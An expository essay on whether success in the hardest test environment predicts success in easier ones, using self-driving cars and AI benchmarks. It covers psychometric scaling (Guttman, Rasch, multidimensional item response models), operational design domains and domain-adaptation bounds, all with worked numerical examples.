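# Does mastering the hardest test environment carry over to easier ones?

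## What is claimed when people say the hardest test is enough?

Developers of self-driving cars often reason that a car that can drive in San Francisco can drive in a quiet suburb. People who evaluate other AI systems reason the same way when they pick the hardest exam or programming test they can find and treat a good result as evidence that the system can do ordinary work. If the reasoning holds, it saves a lot of testing. But "the hardest test is enough" can mean at least three different things, and good evidence for one may not support the others.

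Shashua (2018), in *If You Can Drive in Jerusalem You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere*, announced that Mobileye, a maker of self-driving technology, had begun testing cars in Jerusalem, a city with aggressive drivers, imperfectly marked roads, complicated merges and pedestrians who don't always use crosswalks. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, wanted to show that the technology can work "in any geography and under all driving conditions", which goes further than the "almost" in his title. Kyle Vogt, who ran General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise, made a similar case for San Francisco. In DeBord's *GM is testing its autonomous cars*, Vogt calls the city the "fastest path" to deploying such cars at scale and says that software built in the suburbs would need "a complete tear-up" before it worked in a dense city.

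Political scientists use the same logic to test theories. Levy, in *Case Studies*, calls it the "Sinatra inference", after the song lyric about making it in New York and therefore anywhere. A researcher picks a case that the theory ought to get wrong, given everything known beforehand. If the theory fits even there, confidence in it rises a lot, while a failure changes little because nobody expected it to fit. Levy requires that the theory make fairly precise predictions, that measurement error be low, and that the researcher specify in advance which evidence would count against the theory.

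For cars, the asymmetry means that failure in San Francisco is poor evidence of failure in the suburb. Inferring success in the suburb from success in San Francisco also requires some reason to think that San Francisco is the place where *this car* is least likely to succeed. The city's reputation among human drivers may not be such a reason.

### Environments, difficulty and transfer

An environment is the set of situations a system meets in one setting, how often it meets each of them, and what counts as acting correctly there. Cities differ in all three. Quartz's *Waymo self driving cars will go fully driverless in San Francisco* contrasts flat, sunny Phoenix with foggy, hilly San Francisco. According to Vogt, as reported in Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing*, Cruise's cars had to pass in the opposing lane 422 times per 1,000 miles in San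 Francisco and 17 times in the Phoenix suburbs. Correct behaviour also varies. Waymo's *Cities, freeways, airports* (2022) mentions the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which the first driver waiting to turn left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green. The turn is illegal, but a car that treats it only as a violation will misjudge what is about to happen.

Difficulty is how often a stated group of people or systems fails at a task, so it depends on which group is chosen. Fog hinders a human driver, or a car that sees only through cameras, more than it hinders a car with radar. What is hard for people can also differ widely from what is hard for language models. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. One way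 to handle this is to base difficulty on the systems' own results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates how hard each question is from the answers of thousands of language models. These estimates measure difficulty for language models, and a teacher might sort the same questions differently.

Distribution shift is a change in the mix of situations between the place where developers trained or tested a system and the place where people use it. It can raise the system's error rate even when the new place contains no new kinds of situation. Suppose a self-driving car makes a mistake at 10% of unlit junctions and in 1% of all other situations. If unlit junctions make up 1% of situations in the city, its overall error rate there is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.1%. If they make up 30% in a suburb, the same car's error rate is 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 1%, or 3.7%,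 more than three times as high. In the extreme case, the car meets a situation that never came up in training, so it has had no practice with it. Bengio and colleagues call a breakdown of that kind an out-of-distribution failure.

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the usual method as splitting a collection of data in two, letting developers do whatever they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the rest. A benchmark is therefore a small environment that, unlike a city, has a fixed mix of situations and an agreed answer key.

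Transfer is the effect that training or success on one set of tasks has on another. In hard-to-easy transfer, training or success on harder tasks leads to improvement or success on easier ones. In easy-to-hard transfer, training on easier tasks improves performance on harder ones. People who say the hardest test is enough are claiming one of three versions of hard-to-easy transfer.

### Three claims

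The training claim is that practice in the hardest environment teaches a system to handle the easier ones. In support, Vogt told reporters that a car that runs into difficult situations more often gives engineers more examples to work on, so the software improves faster. The claim is causal because it compares a system that had the hard practice with what the same system would have been without it.

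The prediction claim is that success in the hardest environment predicts success elsewhere, however the system came to succeed. The prediction could be accurate even for a car that learned everything in a simulator. Researchers rely on a similar claim whenever they quote a test score as a measure of some general skill. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* says that researchers and practitioners "expect (or hope)" that a model that does well on one dataset will do well on other datasets for the same task.

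The ranking claim is that the system that does best on the hard test also does best on the others. This may be all that a buyer who must choose among several products needs to know, but it only compares the products, so it can be true even if all of them are bad.

Companies tend not to separate the training claim from the prediction claim. In Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov describes the goal as a driver whose "capabilities and performance transfer well between geographies". The training claim is about transferring capabilities, while transferring performance is closer to the prediction claim, and a company could achieve one without the other. Waymo's engineers seem to know this. *Cities, freeways, airports* reports that skills from dense streets were "transferring smoothly" to downtown Phoenix and its airport, but it also separates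 the parts of safety evaluation that are the same everywhere from the parts that depend on context. Waymo would not need the context-dependent parts if it fully trusted the prediction claim.

### An invented example

Suppose three companies each give a car a month of practice, only in the centre of a city. Each car makes 100 test trips in each of two suburbs before and after that month, and 100 in the city centre after it. School buses are common in one of the suburbs, and traffic in both directions must stop when a bus flashes its lights. No school buses run in the city centre. The numbers below are trips without a mistake. Nothing else about the cars changed during the month, and chance did not affect the results.

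| Car | City, after practice | School-bus suburb, before and after | Plain suburb, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60, then 80 | 97, then 97 |
| B | 90 | 55, then 75 | 98, then 98 |
| C | 85 | 50, then 70 | 99, then 99 |

In the school-bus suburb, the training claim is true, since every car made 20 more good trips after a month in the city. The ranking claim is also true, because A beats B and B beats C, just as in the city. The prediction claim is false, because car A made 95 good trips out of 100 in the city but far fewer in the suburb.

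In the plain suburb, by contrast, only the prediction claim holds, because every car does better there than in the city. City practice made no difference to how well the cars drove there, so the training claim is false. The order of the three cars is reversed, so the ranking claim is false too. The training claim can also hold when the ranking claim fails. If car C had improved from 50 to 90 in the school-bus suburb, city practice would still have helped all three cars, but the worst car in the city would have become the best in the suburb.

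After their month of practice, the school-bus suburb is harder for these three cars than either the city or the other place they might be sent, though a human driver would probably find the suburb restful.

### The evidence each claim needs

The right evidence for the training claim is a controlled experiment. Researchers train one copy of a system on hard tasks and another on the same amount of easy material, give a third no further training, and test all three on the same easy tasks. Studies of language models come close to this design. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) kept the test fixed and varied only whether the models trained on easy or hard examples, but the test questions were hard, so that comparison is evidence about easy-to-hard transfer. How finely researchers divide the tasks also matters. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty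 Levels* criticizes earlier studies for often sorting questions into just "easy" and "hard", which can hide results at intermediate difficulties.

A robotaxi company's move from one city to the next lacks the controls of such an experiment. By its own account, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, tested in 13 US states and run billions of miles in simulation by the time it was preparing for downtown Phoenix. If the cars did well there, training in San Francisco may have been the reason, or a small part of it, but there is no copy of the system without that training to compare them with.

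Testing the prediction claim requires measuring one system in several environments. The software version should stay the same throughout, because if engineers patch it between cities, the results will also reflect the patches. Levy's condition that failure be defined beforehand applies here too. Failures in an easy environment are rare, so the test needs many trips. A car that completes 300 suburban trips without a mistake could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be making mistakes on as many as one trip in a hundred.

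To test the ranking claim, evaluators need to measure many systems on several tests. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would agree on the full ranking one time in six by chance. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps), provides this kind of data for nine models on nine benchmarks.

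In real results, as in the invented suburb, the ranking claim can hold where the prediction claim fails. In the image-recognition research of the 2010s, according to the Max Planck Institute article, the order of models replicated from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, but their accuracies did not. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a similar split when predicting agents' results on a full benchmark from a selection of its tasks. With the best selection methods, the rank correlation between predicted and actual order, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far two lists agree, stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 under every condition tried. Predictions of the scores were much less reliable. On one web-browsing benchmark, when the agents ran on supporting software that was not in the data used to fit the prediction method, the score predictions were worse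 than guessing the average score for every agent, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. The selected tasks came from the same benchmark as the rest, so these results don't prove that a hard test ranks systems correctly for an easy one.

Ndzomga's work also shows a problem with ranking systems by the hardest test, which is that a task almost every system fails can't separate them. In the statistical model that Ndzomga borrows from educational testing, the information a task gives about a system's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the system solves the task. This product is 0.25 when the odds are even and about 0.05 when the system solves the task one time in twenty. Ndzomga therefore kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This selection preserved the rankings better than the alternatives, which included choosing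 the hardest tasks.

### What one test saves and what an error costs

A single test is attractive mostly because it saves money and time. The nine-by-nine comparison of agents took 21,730 runs and about $40,000 of computing. Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent through the benchmarks from that leaderboard at roughly $800, and the most expensive single run on one of them at $2,829. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a set of programming tasks costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, and developers may want dozens of passes while still changing the system. Testing cars also requires paying for vehicles and staff in every new city. Shashua advertised a route to verified safety that would not require billions of miles of road testing.

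When the assumption is wrong, users are the first to discover the weakness. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) covers 28 documented cases from education, healthcare and software engineering in which systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. The researchers gathered the cases to study that disconnect, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how common it is. Bengio and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from a much broader survey. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world.

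Errors on public roads can harm people who are not customers. Mission Local (2023) reported that by August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had logged 55 incidents of robotaxis obstructing emergency vehicles or crews. That month, state regulators had Cruise halve its fleet in the city. A company may also have to withdraw from a setting that looks simpler than the one where it became known. Freeways have no crosswalks and hardly any cyclists, but Pejakovic (2026) reported in *Waymo zieht fahrerlose Robotaxis von US-Autobahnen ab* that Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways across the United States in November 2026.

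## When can environments be ranked on one scale of difficulty?

Calling a freeway easier than a city street assumes that both can be ranked on one scale of difficulty, and that a car that can handle the city street will usually handle the freeway. Psychologists encountered the same assumption when they built exams and attitude surveys. Since the 1940s, they have worked out how to state it exactly and check it against results.

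### Guttman's perfect scale

Louis Guttman published the strictest version of such a scale in 1944. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a task also passes every easier task, so you can tell which tasks a person passed from how many they passed. Guttman looked for these scales by eye. According to *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), a short note that quotes from his paper, he drew a chart with a row for each type of person and a column for each possible answer, then rearranged it until the marks formed a parallelogram. Later researchers gave each task a single column, which turns the parallelogram into a triangle.

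Suppose four cars attempt the same four drives:

| Car | Parking lot | Suburb | Downtown | Downtown, rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The passes form a triangle, so this is a perfect scale. Four other cars could pass each drive just as often without forming one:

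| Car | Parking lot | Suburb | Downtown | Downtown, rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 6 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 7 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 8 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Car 7 passed both downtown tests, including the one at rush hour, but failed the suburban one. A Guttman error is a pair of tasks in which the test-taker passes the harder one and fails the easier one, so car 7 has two errors and the other cars have none.

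Whether two errors are a lot depends on how many would be expected by chance. Van Schuur (2003), in *Mokken Scale Analysis*, a guide to a version of Guttman's method that tolerates more errors, uses a coefficient called H to make this comparison. H is 1 minus the ratio of observed errors to the errors expected if results on different tasks were unrelated. In his example, 60 of 100 people pass an easy task and 20 pass a hard one. By chance, 8 people would be expected to pass only the hard task (20 × 40/100). If 2 people do so, H is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, a set of tasks needs an H above 0.3 to count as a scale. Cars 5 to 8 have two errors where 1.25 would be expected by chance, so their H is −0.6.

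An older measure is the coefficient of reproducibility, the share of all answers that fit the pattern. Its usual benchmark, 0.90, is less demanding than it sounds. In *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, from California State University, Northridge, ten people answer five questions and 5 of the 50 answers don't fit the pattern, so reproducibility is exactly 0.90. But guessing the most common answer to each question would already get 60% of the answers right, so the scale adds only 30 of the remaining 40 percentage points.

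David Andrich points out that data come closer to a Guttman scale when the tasks lie far apart in difficulty and the people vary widely in ability. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, found in simulations that a reproducibility of 0.90 implies a group with a wide range of ability. So a set of drives ranging from a parking lot to downtown at rush hour may look like a neat scale mostly because no two drives are similar in difficulty.

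### A scale with chance in it

A car can pass a junction on Monday and fail at the same junction on Tuesday, which a Guttman scale doesn't allow for. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch dealt with this in 1960 by making each result a matter of probability. His model places every person's ability and every task's difficulty on the same scale, and sets

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

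This is the simplest model in item response theory, a family of statistical models that use right and wrong answers to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Ndzomga's p × (1 − p) rule for choosing informative tasks comes from the same family.

In Rasch's model, a car with ability 2 succeeds 50% of the time on a task of difficulty 2. On an easy task of difficulty −1, its ability exceeds the difficulty by 3, so it succeeds 1/(1 + exp(−3)) = 95.3% of the time and fails about 47 of every 1,000 such tasks. The model treats one system's results on different tasks as independent, so the car fails the easy task 4.7% of the time even when it has just passed the hard one.

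Hard scores predict easy scores in this model. Because the two tasks are 3 apart, the odds of success on the easy one are always about 20 times the odds on the hard one. If a better car passes the hard task 98% of the time, or 49 times for every failure, it will pass the easy one about 984 times for every failure, or 99.9% of the time. Even in this best case for prediction, the hard score gives only a probability of success on the easy task. Easy situations also tend to be numerous, which gives a car more chances to fail. The first car completes a drive of ten easy tasks without a failure only 62% of the time.

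Rasch assumed that ability matters equally on every task. The two-parameter model relaxes this by multiplying the gap between ability and difficulty by a slope that can differ between tasks. A shallow slope means success depends less on ability and more on other things. As van Schuur explains, the success curves of two tasks can then cross. Suppose a merge has difficulty 0 and a slope of 0.5, because much depends on other drivers, while a construction zone has difficulty 1 and a slope of 2. A weak car with ability −2 passes the merge 27% of the time and the construction zone 0.2% of the time, while a strong car with ability 3 passes them 82% and 98% of the time.

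A single ability describes both cars here, and the strong car does better on both tasks. But the construction zone is harder than the other task for the weak car and easier for the strong car. One order of difficulty can hold for every system only if the curves do not cross.

### Two skills that must both succeed

Driving in heavy traffic and driving in snow may require separate skills. If a trip goes well only when both skills are good enough, its chance of success is the product of two Rasch probabilities, one for each skill. In the example below, a dense, dry city has a difficulty of 2 for traffic and −4 for snow, while a quiet, snowy town has difficulties of 0 and 1.

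| Car's ability (traffic, snow) | Dense, dry city (2, −4) | Quiet, snowy town (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, −1 | 0.73 × 0.95 = 0.70 | 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.11 |
| 1, 3 | 0.27 × 1.00 = 0.27 | 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.64 |

The city is easier than the town for one car and harder for the other, so the two environments can't be ranked on one scale of difficulty. More practice in city traffic would barely help the first car in the town. If that practice raised its traffic ability from 3 to 10, its chance of a good trip in the town would rise only from 0.11 to 0.12.

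Psychometricians call this a non-compensatory model, because strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in the other. A compensatory model adds the abilities together before converting them to a probability. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains that success is likely when either skill is high in a compensatory model, and when both are high in a non-compensatory one. Suppose the first car's abilities added up to 2, and the demands to −2 in the city and 1 in the town. Its chances of success would then be 98% in the city and 73% in the town, so the snow would hardly be a problem.

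With equal weights like these, the sum behaves as a single ability, and the city is easier than the town for every car. If the skills had different weights in the two places, the order could again reverse for some cars, even though one skill can make up for another. Whether skills can compensate in this way depends on the task. A student can sometimes make up for weak algebra with a good memory for worked examples, but a car that can't find the lane under snow probably can't make up for it by merging well.

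Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 language models on 1,040 planning problems of eight types. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step, or kept notes in files as they worked. A statistical model in which success requires both of two skills fit the results better than one with a single ability, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. One skill seems to involve working out whether an action is possible and what it changes. The other seems to involve working out which situations any sequence of actions could reach, and which steps every route to the goal must include. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first skill but barely changed the second.

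A compensatory model, in which strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, barely improved on a model with one skill. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the skills aren't interchangeable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their compensatory model weights both skills equally on every problem. That makes it equivalent to a single-ability model, so it had little room to improve the fit. The better evidence is that the non-compensatory model raised accuracy in predicting held-out results from 84.7% to 86.1%. The average gain is small, but the fit also revealed a skill on which larger models had made little progress.

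### Checking results for a single scale

Finding out whether environments form one scale of difficulty requires results from many systems of the same kind; inspecting the list of environments isn't enough. Results from people are an unreliable substitute for results from AI models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that language models standing in for human test-takers can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

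Rasch's own check uses people who pass exactly one of two tasks. In his model, the share of them who passed the easier task depends only on the difference in difficulty between the two tasks. For tasks of difficulty −1 and 2, that share is about 95% among both good and bad drivers. A researcher can therefore split the test-takers into groups in any way and check whether the share is the same in each group.

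Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, describes checking four intelligence tests against the model. Number sequences and letter patterns fit, but geometric figures and verbal analogies did not, although the test's constructor had designed all four with equal care. The figures and analogies had been too easy, so the constructor had cut the time allowed. The questions were unchanged, but the shorter time limit made these tests measure speed as well as ability. When Rasch grouped people by how fast they worked, the model held within each group.

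Translation can have a similar effect. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 language models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages and estimated the problems' difficulty separately in each language. The rank correlation of difficulty between pairs of languages averaged 0.50. It was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu, so a difficulty order fitted in French would be a poor guide to which problems are hard in Telugu. Some problems kept nearly the same rank in every language, while others moved far up or down the list. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, the researchers could trace the instability to particular problems.

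Within one benchmark, a single order of difficulty may work well enough. *Zipbench* (2026) plots the success rates of 20 language models against question difficulty on four benchmarks, and finds one order consistent with all 20. But the plots use local averages, which could hide individual questions that don't fit the order. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one dimension might be enough because language models all start by learning to predict text from the internet, and this shared training may dominate their results. Robotaxis from different companies, with different sensors and maps, may have less in common.

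Misfit statistics help identify single tasks that don't fit a scale. Van Schuur gives an example from a survey in which 1,019 Dutch people answered nine questions about religious beliefs. If the questions form a scale, people who say yes to more of the other eight should be more likely to believe in reincarnation. The share of believers rises from 7% among people with no other yes to 98% among those with seven, but then falls to 93% among those with all eight. The drop is small but statistically significant at the usual threshold. Perhaps some of the most devout belonged to churches that reject reincarnation. A survey researcher can get a cleaner scale by dropping such a question, and an evaluator can do the same with driving situations that don't fit, but the car will still encounter those situations.

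Factor analysis looks for a few factors, or shared sources of variation, that could have produced the correlations among all the tasks. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how many tasks' worth of variation it accounts for, and a common rule keeps only factors with an eigenvalue above 1. On pass-or-fail data, this rule can find too many factors. Van Schuur constructed a perfect Guttman scale from six political activities, three of them rare, such as running for office, and three common, such as voting for president. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, gave eigenvalues of 3.36 and 1.71 and separated the rare activities from the common ones, as if they measured two different things.

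Keeping only factors with eigenvalues above 1 can also find too few factors. Smaller factors can matter even when the first one dominates, as does the general factor that researchers report across AI benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator runs ten driving tests. Nine involve traffic and correlate with one another at 0.8, while the tenth, in snow, is unrelated to the rest. The first factor has an eigenvalue of 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4 and accounts for 74% of the variation. Snow gets its own factor with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the rule drops it. But the 74% mostly reflects how many traffic tests the evaluator chose to run, and is little help in predicting performance in a town where it snows all winter. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly warns that a high average correlation between questions can hide several dimensions.

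The problem is worse if every car drives equally badly in snow. As Rasch noted, correlations between tasks come mainly from differences between the people who do them. If the cars don't differ in snow, their snow results can't correlate with their other results, so factor analysis can't detect the skill at all.

A more convincing test is whether extra dimensions help predict results that the researchers held back. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this test to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that AI models should refuse. The paper first rejects a single factor by comparing the eigenvalues with those of random data that have the same pass rates. That comparison isn't conclusive, because the spurious split in van Schuur's example wasn't random either. But a model with separate dimensions for standard requests, requests with added context and requests involving copyrighted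 text predicted the held-back results better than the best one-dimensional model, with an average error score of 0.258 against 0.322.

### Roads differ in more than two ways

Two skills were enough to prevent a ranking on one scale, and driving environments vary in far more than two respects. Engineers have had to list these respects to specify each automated vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), the standard SAE J3016 covers environmental, geographical and time limits, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

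The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) goes into more detail, sorting operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, such as other road users. Scenery alone includes the road's type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface, as well as junctions and temporary structures. Rainfall, snowfall, wind, airborne particles and lighting have separate entries. Hedhli and Jouve (2022), in *Operational Design Domain*, list 28 attributes under six themes for a French research project, and divide most of them further. One subdivision is the road's compass direction, which they link to glare from a low sun. Even if each of the 28 attributes had only two possible values, there would be about 268 million combinations.

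The number of attributes is partly a choice. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) proposes a simpler list because ISO's is so detailed, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a comparison of published lists, which all relate to J3016 but have slightly different numbers of categories. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) objects to the name because ISO's list describes environments, whereas a design domain belongs to one vehicle and changes whenever engineers change its sensors. No list is complete, and ISO accepts that a practical definition won't cover everything a vehicle may meet on the road.

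A cautious way to compare environments is attribute by attribute. Environment A is harder than B only if A demands at least as much on every attribute and more on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial order because some pairs can't be ranked. A dense, snowy city with demands of 2 and 1 is harder than both the dry city and the snowy town from the earlier example, but neither of them is harder than the other.

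When one place demands at least as much as another on every attribute, and success requires every skill, the first place is at least as hard for any car. The chance of success is the product of the chances of meeting each demand. Raising a demand lowers one of those chances and leaves the others unchanged, so the harder place can't have the higher success rate. But when each place demands more than the other on some attribute, no ranking holds for every car. If one has heavier traffic and the other has more snow, a car whose only weakness is traffic will do worse in the first, and a car whose only weakness is snow will do worse in the second.

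The more attributes two places are compared on, the less likely one is to be harder on all of them. If the difficulty of each attribute were random and unrelated to the others, two places would have a clear order half the time with two attributes, one time in 512 with ten, and about one time in 134 million with 28. Real attributes often go together, since a dense city tends to have more pedestrians, cyclists and construction, so a clear order is much more likely than that. But suburbs and country roads are harder in other ways, since they usually have higher speeds and less street lighting. Some attributes can't be ranked by difficulty at all, such as the region or state in Hedhli and Jouve's list. Regions can differ in which side of the road people drive on, for example, and neither side is a harder version of the other.

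In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate test questions for language models on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, several branches of knowledge and the volume of a task. They wrote a scoring guide for each demand and had a language model apply the guides to 16,108 questions. The ratings are based on the content of the questions, not on failure rates, so they don't depend on which systems took the test. In one illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The abilities add up to 9 and the demands only to 5, but Zhou and colleagues predict failure because the second ability is lower than the second demand. They also trained a separate program to predict success from the demand ratings, and it did better than programs that used the text of the questions,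 especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

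## What must be true for success in a hard environment to carry over?

A car's record in one place can put a bound on how badly it will do in another, even if neither place is harder for every car. How tight that bound is depends on which situations the two places share and how often each one comes up.

A car's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in each situation, weighted by how often that situation occurs, as in the earlier example of unlit junctions. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) treats crash rates the same way.

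### The coverage bound

Suppose a car has the same chance of failing in a given situation wherever it meets it, and the same response is correct in both places. Let h be the share of driving that the situation takes up in the hard environment, e its share in the easy one, and f the car's chance of failing in it. Then

easy failure rate = sum of e × f = sum of (e/h) × h × f ≤ C × sum of h × f = C × hard failure rate,

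where C is the largest value of e/h for any situation. If no situation is more than twice as common in the suburb as in the city, for example, the car fails at most twice as often in the suburb.

C measures coverage, the extent to which situations in one environment also occur in another often enough to learn or test them. A low C means good coverage, and the difficulty of the situations doesn't affect it. C can't be lower than 1 because the shares in each place add up to 100%, so if some situations are rarer in the suburb, others must be more common. The bound can therefore never show that a car is safer in the suburb than in the city, however hard the city is. Showing that requires the failure rate for each situation.

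If a situation never occurs in the hard environment, e/h is infinite and there is no guarantee, so the car might fail every time. The only limit is then how often the situation comes up. If it takes up 2% of suburban driving, it can add at most 2 percentage points to the failure rate there. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) mentions a bound that covers such gaps under the assumption that risk is small wherever the original environment is uninformative. City results can't test that assumption for a car that has only driven in the city.

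*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) proves a family of bounds whose extreme case is the coverage bound. The others use an average of the frequency ratios, which gives a tighter bound when the badly covered situation is very rare. Suppose a situation comes up on one trip in 1,000 in the suburb and one in a million in the city, the two places are otherwise alike, and the car fails on 0.1% of city trips. C is 1,000, so the coverage bound is 100%, while one of the averaged bounds gives 4.5%. Assuming that the car always fails in the rare situation gives an even lower bound of about 0.2%.

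Mansour and colleagues also show that their bounds are nearly as tight as possible for anyone who knows only the overall failure rate. They take a system that sometimes fails and construct a new environment where the inputs it fails on are more common. In that environment, the system's failure rate rises almost to the bound.

### A suburb where the car does worse

Suppose a car has been driving in a dense city and its owner wants to send it to a suburb with many high-speed roads. The figures below are invented.

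| Situation | Share in city | Share in suburb | Suburb share ÷ city share | Car's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense streets | 70% | 5% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Ordinary streets | 29% | 55% | 1.9 | 0.1% |
| High-speed roads | 1% | 40% | 40 | 5% |

In the city, the failure rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.29 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or 0.78%. In the suburb, it is 0.05 × 1% + 0.55 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 5%, or 2.1%. The car fails 2.7 times as often in the supposedly easier suburb, although the car is the same and the suburb has no new kinds of road.

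C is 40, so the coverage bound on the suburban rate is 40 × 0.78%, or 31%, which is correct but useless. The rate would be 31% if all the car's city failures had happened on high-speed roads, because the car would then fail on those roads 78% of the time. Someone who knows only the city total can't rule this out.

The largest ratio from the suburb to the city is 70/5, or 14, so the easy place covers the hard one better than the reverse. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) proves that learning can transfer more easily in one direction than the other. A distance measure that is the same in both directions can't represent this difference.

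### Four ways transfer breaks

A car may still handle a situation that is missing from the hard environment, but there is no guarantee that it will. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe two sets of data points that lie on spheres of different sizes and have no point in common. A system that divides the points with a flat plane through the centre learns equally well from either set, because its answers depend only on a point's direction from the centre. Similarly, if a car's braking depended only on the time left before a collision, practice at 30 miles per hour might carry over to 65. But confidence would then depend on the form of the braking rule, and an engineer would have to check that the car uses it, which is hard with a large neural network.

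Developers can also easily neglect rare situations. In the invented city, eliminating all high-speed failures would lower the overall failure rate by only 0.05 percentage points, while halving failures on dense streets would lower it by 0.35. Engineers who judge their work by the city total will sensibly concentrate on the dense streets. But in the suburb, high-speed failures account for 2.0 percentage points of the 2.1% overall failure rate.

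Two places can also require different actions in the same scene. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City that is illegal unless a sign allows it. Similarly, drivers must keep left in London but right in Paris. In such cases, the coverage bound fails even if each scene is as common in one place as in the other, because the derivation assumed that the correct action was the same in both.

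The last problem is that a car may stay as cautious in easier environments as it needed to be in the hardest one. Suppose a car can slow down whenever another vehicle might cut in, and that the delay counts as 1 unit of harm and having to brake hard counts as 100. If vehicles cut in one time in 20 in the city, not slowing causes 5 units of harm on average, so the car should slow down. If they cut in one time in 2,000 in the suburb, not slowing causes 0.05 units on average, so a car that still slows down causes 20 times as much harm as one that doesn't. A tester who counts only collisions and hard braking won't notice the unnecessary delay, since the car looks excellent by those measures.

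A hard environment can also be a better place to learn than the easy one itself. For example, a self-driving car may need to learn the smallest gap in traffic it can safely merge into. Dense traffic offers many gaps close to that limit, while most gaps in a quiet suburb are too large to show where it is. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this advantage "super-transfer". In their model of a similar problem, the error after n examples can shrink in proportion to 1/n² when the examples come from a favourable source, but only to 1/n when they come from the place where the system will work. This is a good theoretical argument for the training claim, that a system can learn to handle the rest by practising in the hardest place. However, the argument requires the best rule to be the same in both places. It also doesn't extend to unrelated skills, since a car learns nothing about school buses from extra examples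 near the merging limit.

### The theory of domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of how to apply what a system learned in one environment, the source, to another, the target. Its best-known bounds come from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who give the example of a spam filter that developers trained on one group's email and want to adapt for a new user. Their first bound is

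target error ≤ source error + difference in the mix + difference in the correct answers.

The difference in the mix is twice the gap in probability between the two places, for whichever set of situations makes that gap largest. In the invented example, dense streets make up 70% of driving in one place and 5% in the other, so the gap is 65 percentage points and the difference in the mix is 130%. Because that is above 100%, the bound doesn't rule out the car failing all the time.

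Ben-David and colleagues' second bound counts only differences that could matter to the kinds of rules a system is able to learn:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling allowance + λ.

Two rules that the system could have learned may disagree more often in one environment than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of rules. Researchers can estimate it without knowing any correct answers. In practice, they train a classifier to tell which environment an example came from, and if it does little better than guessing, the divergence is small. The sampling allowance covers the error from estimating with limited data, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

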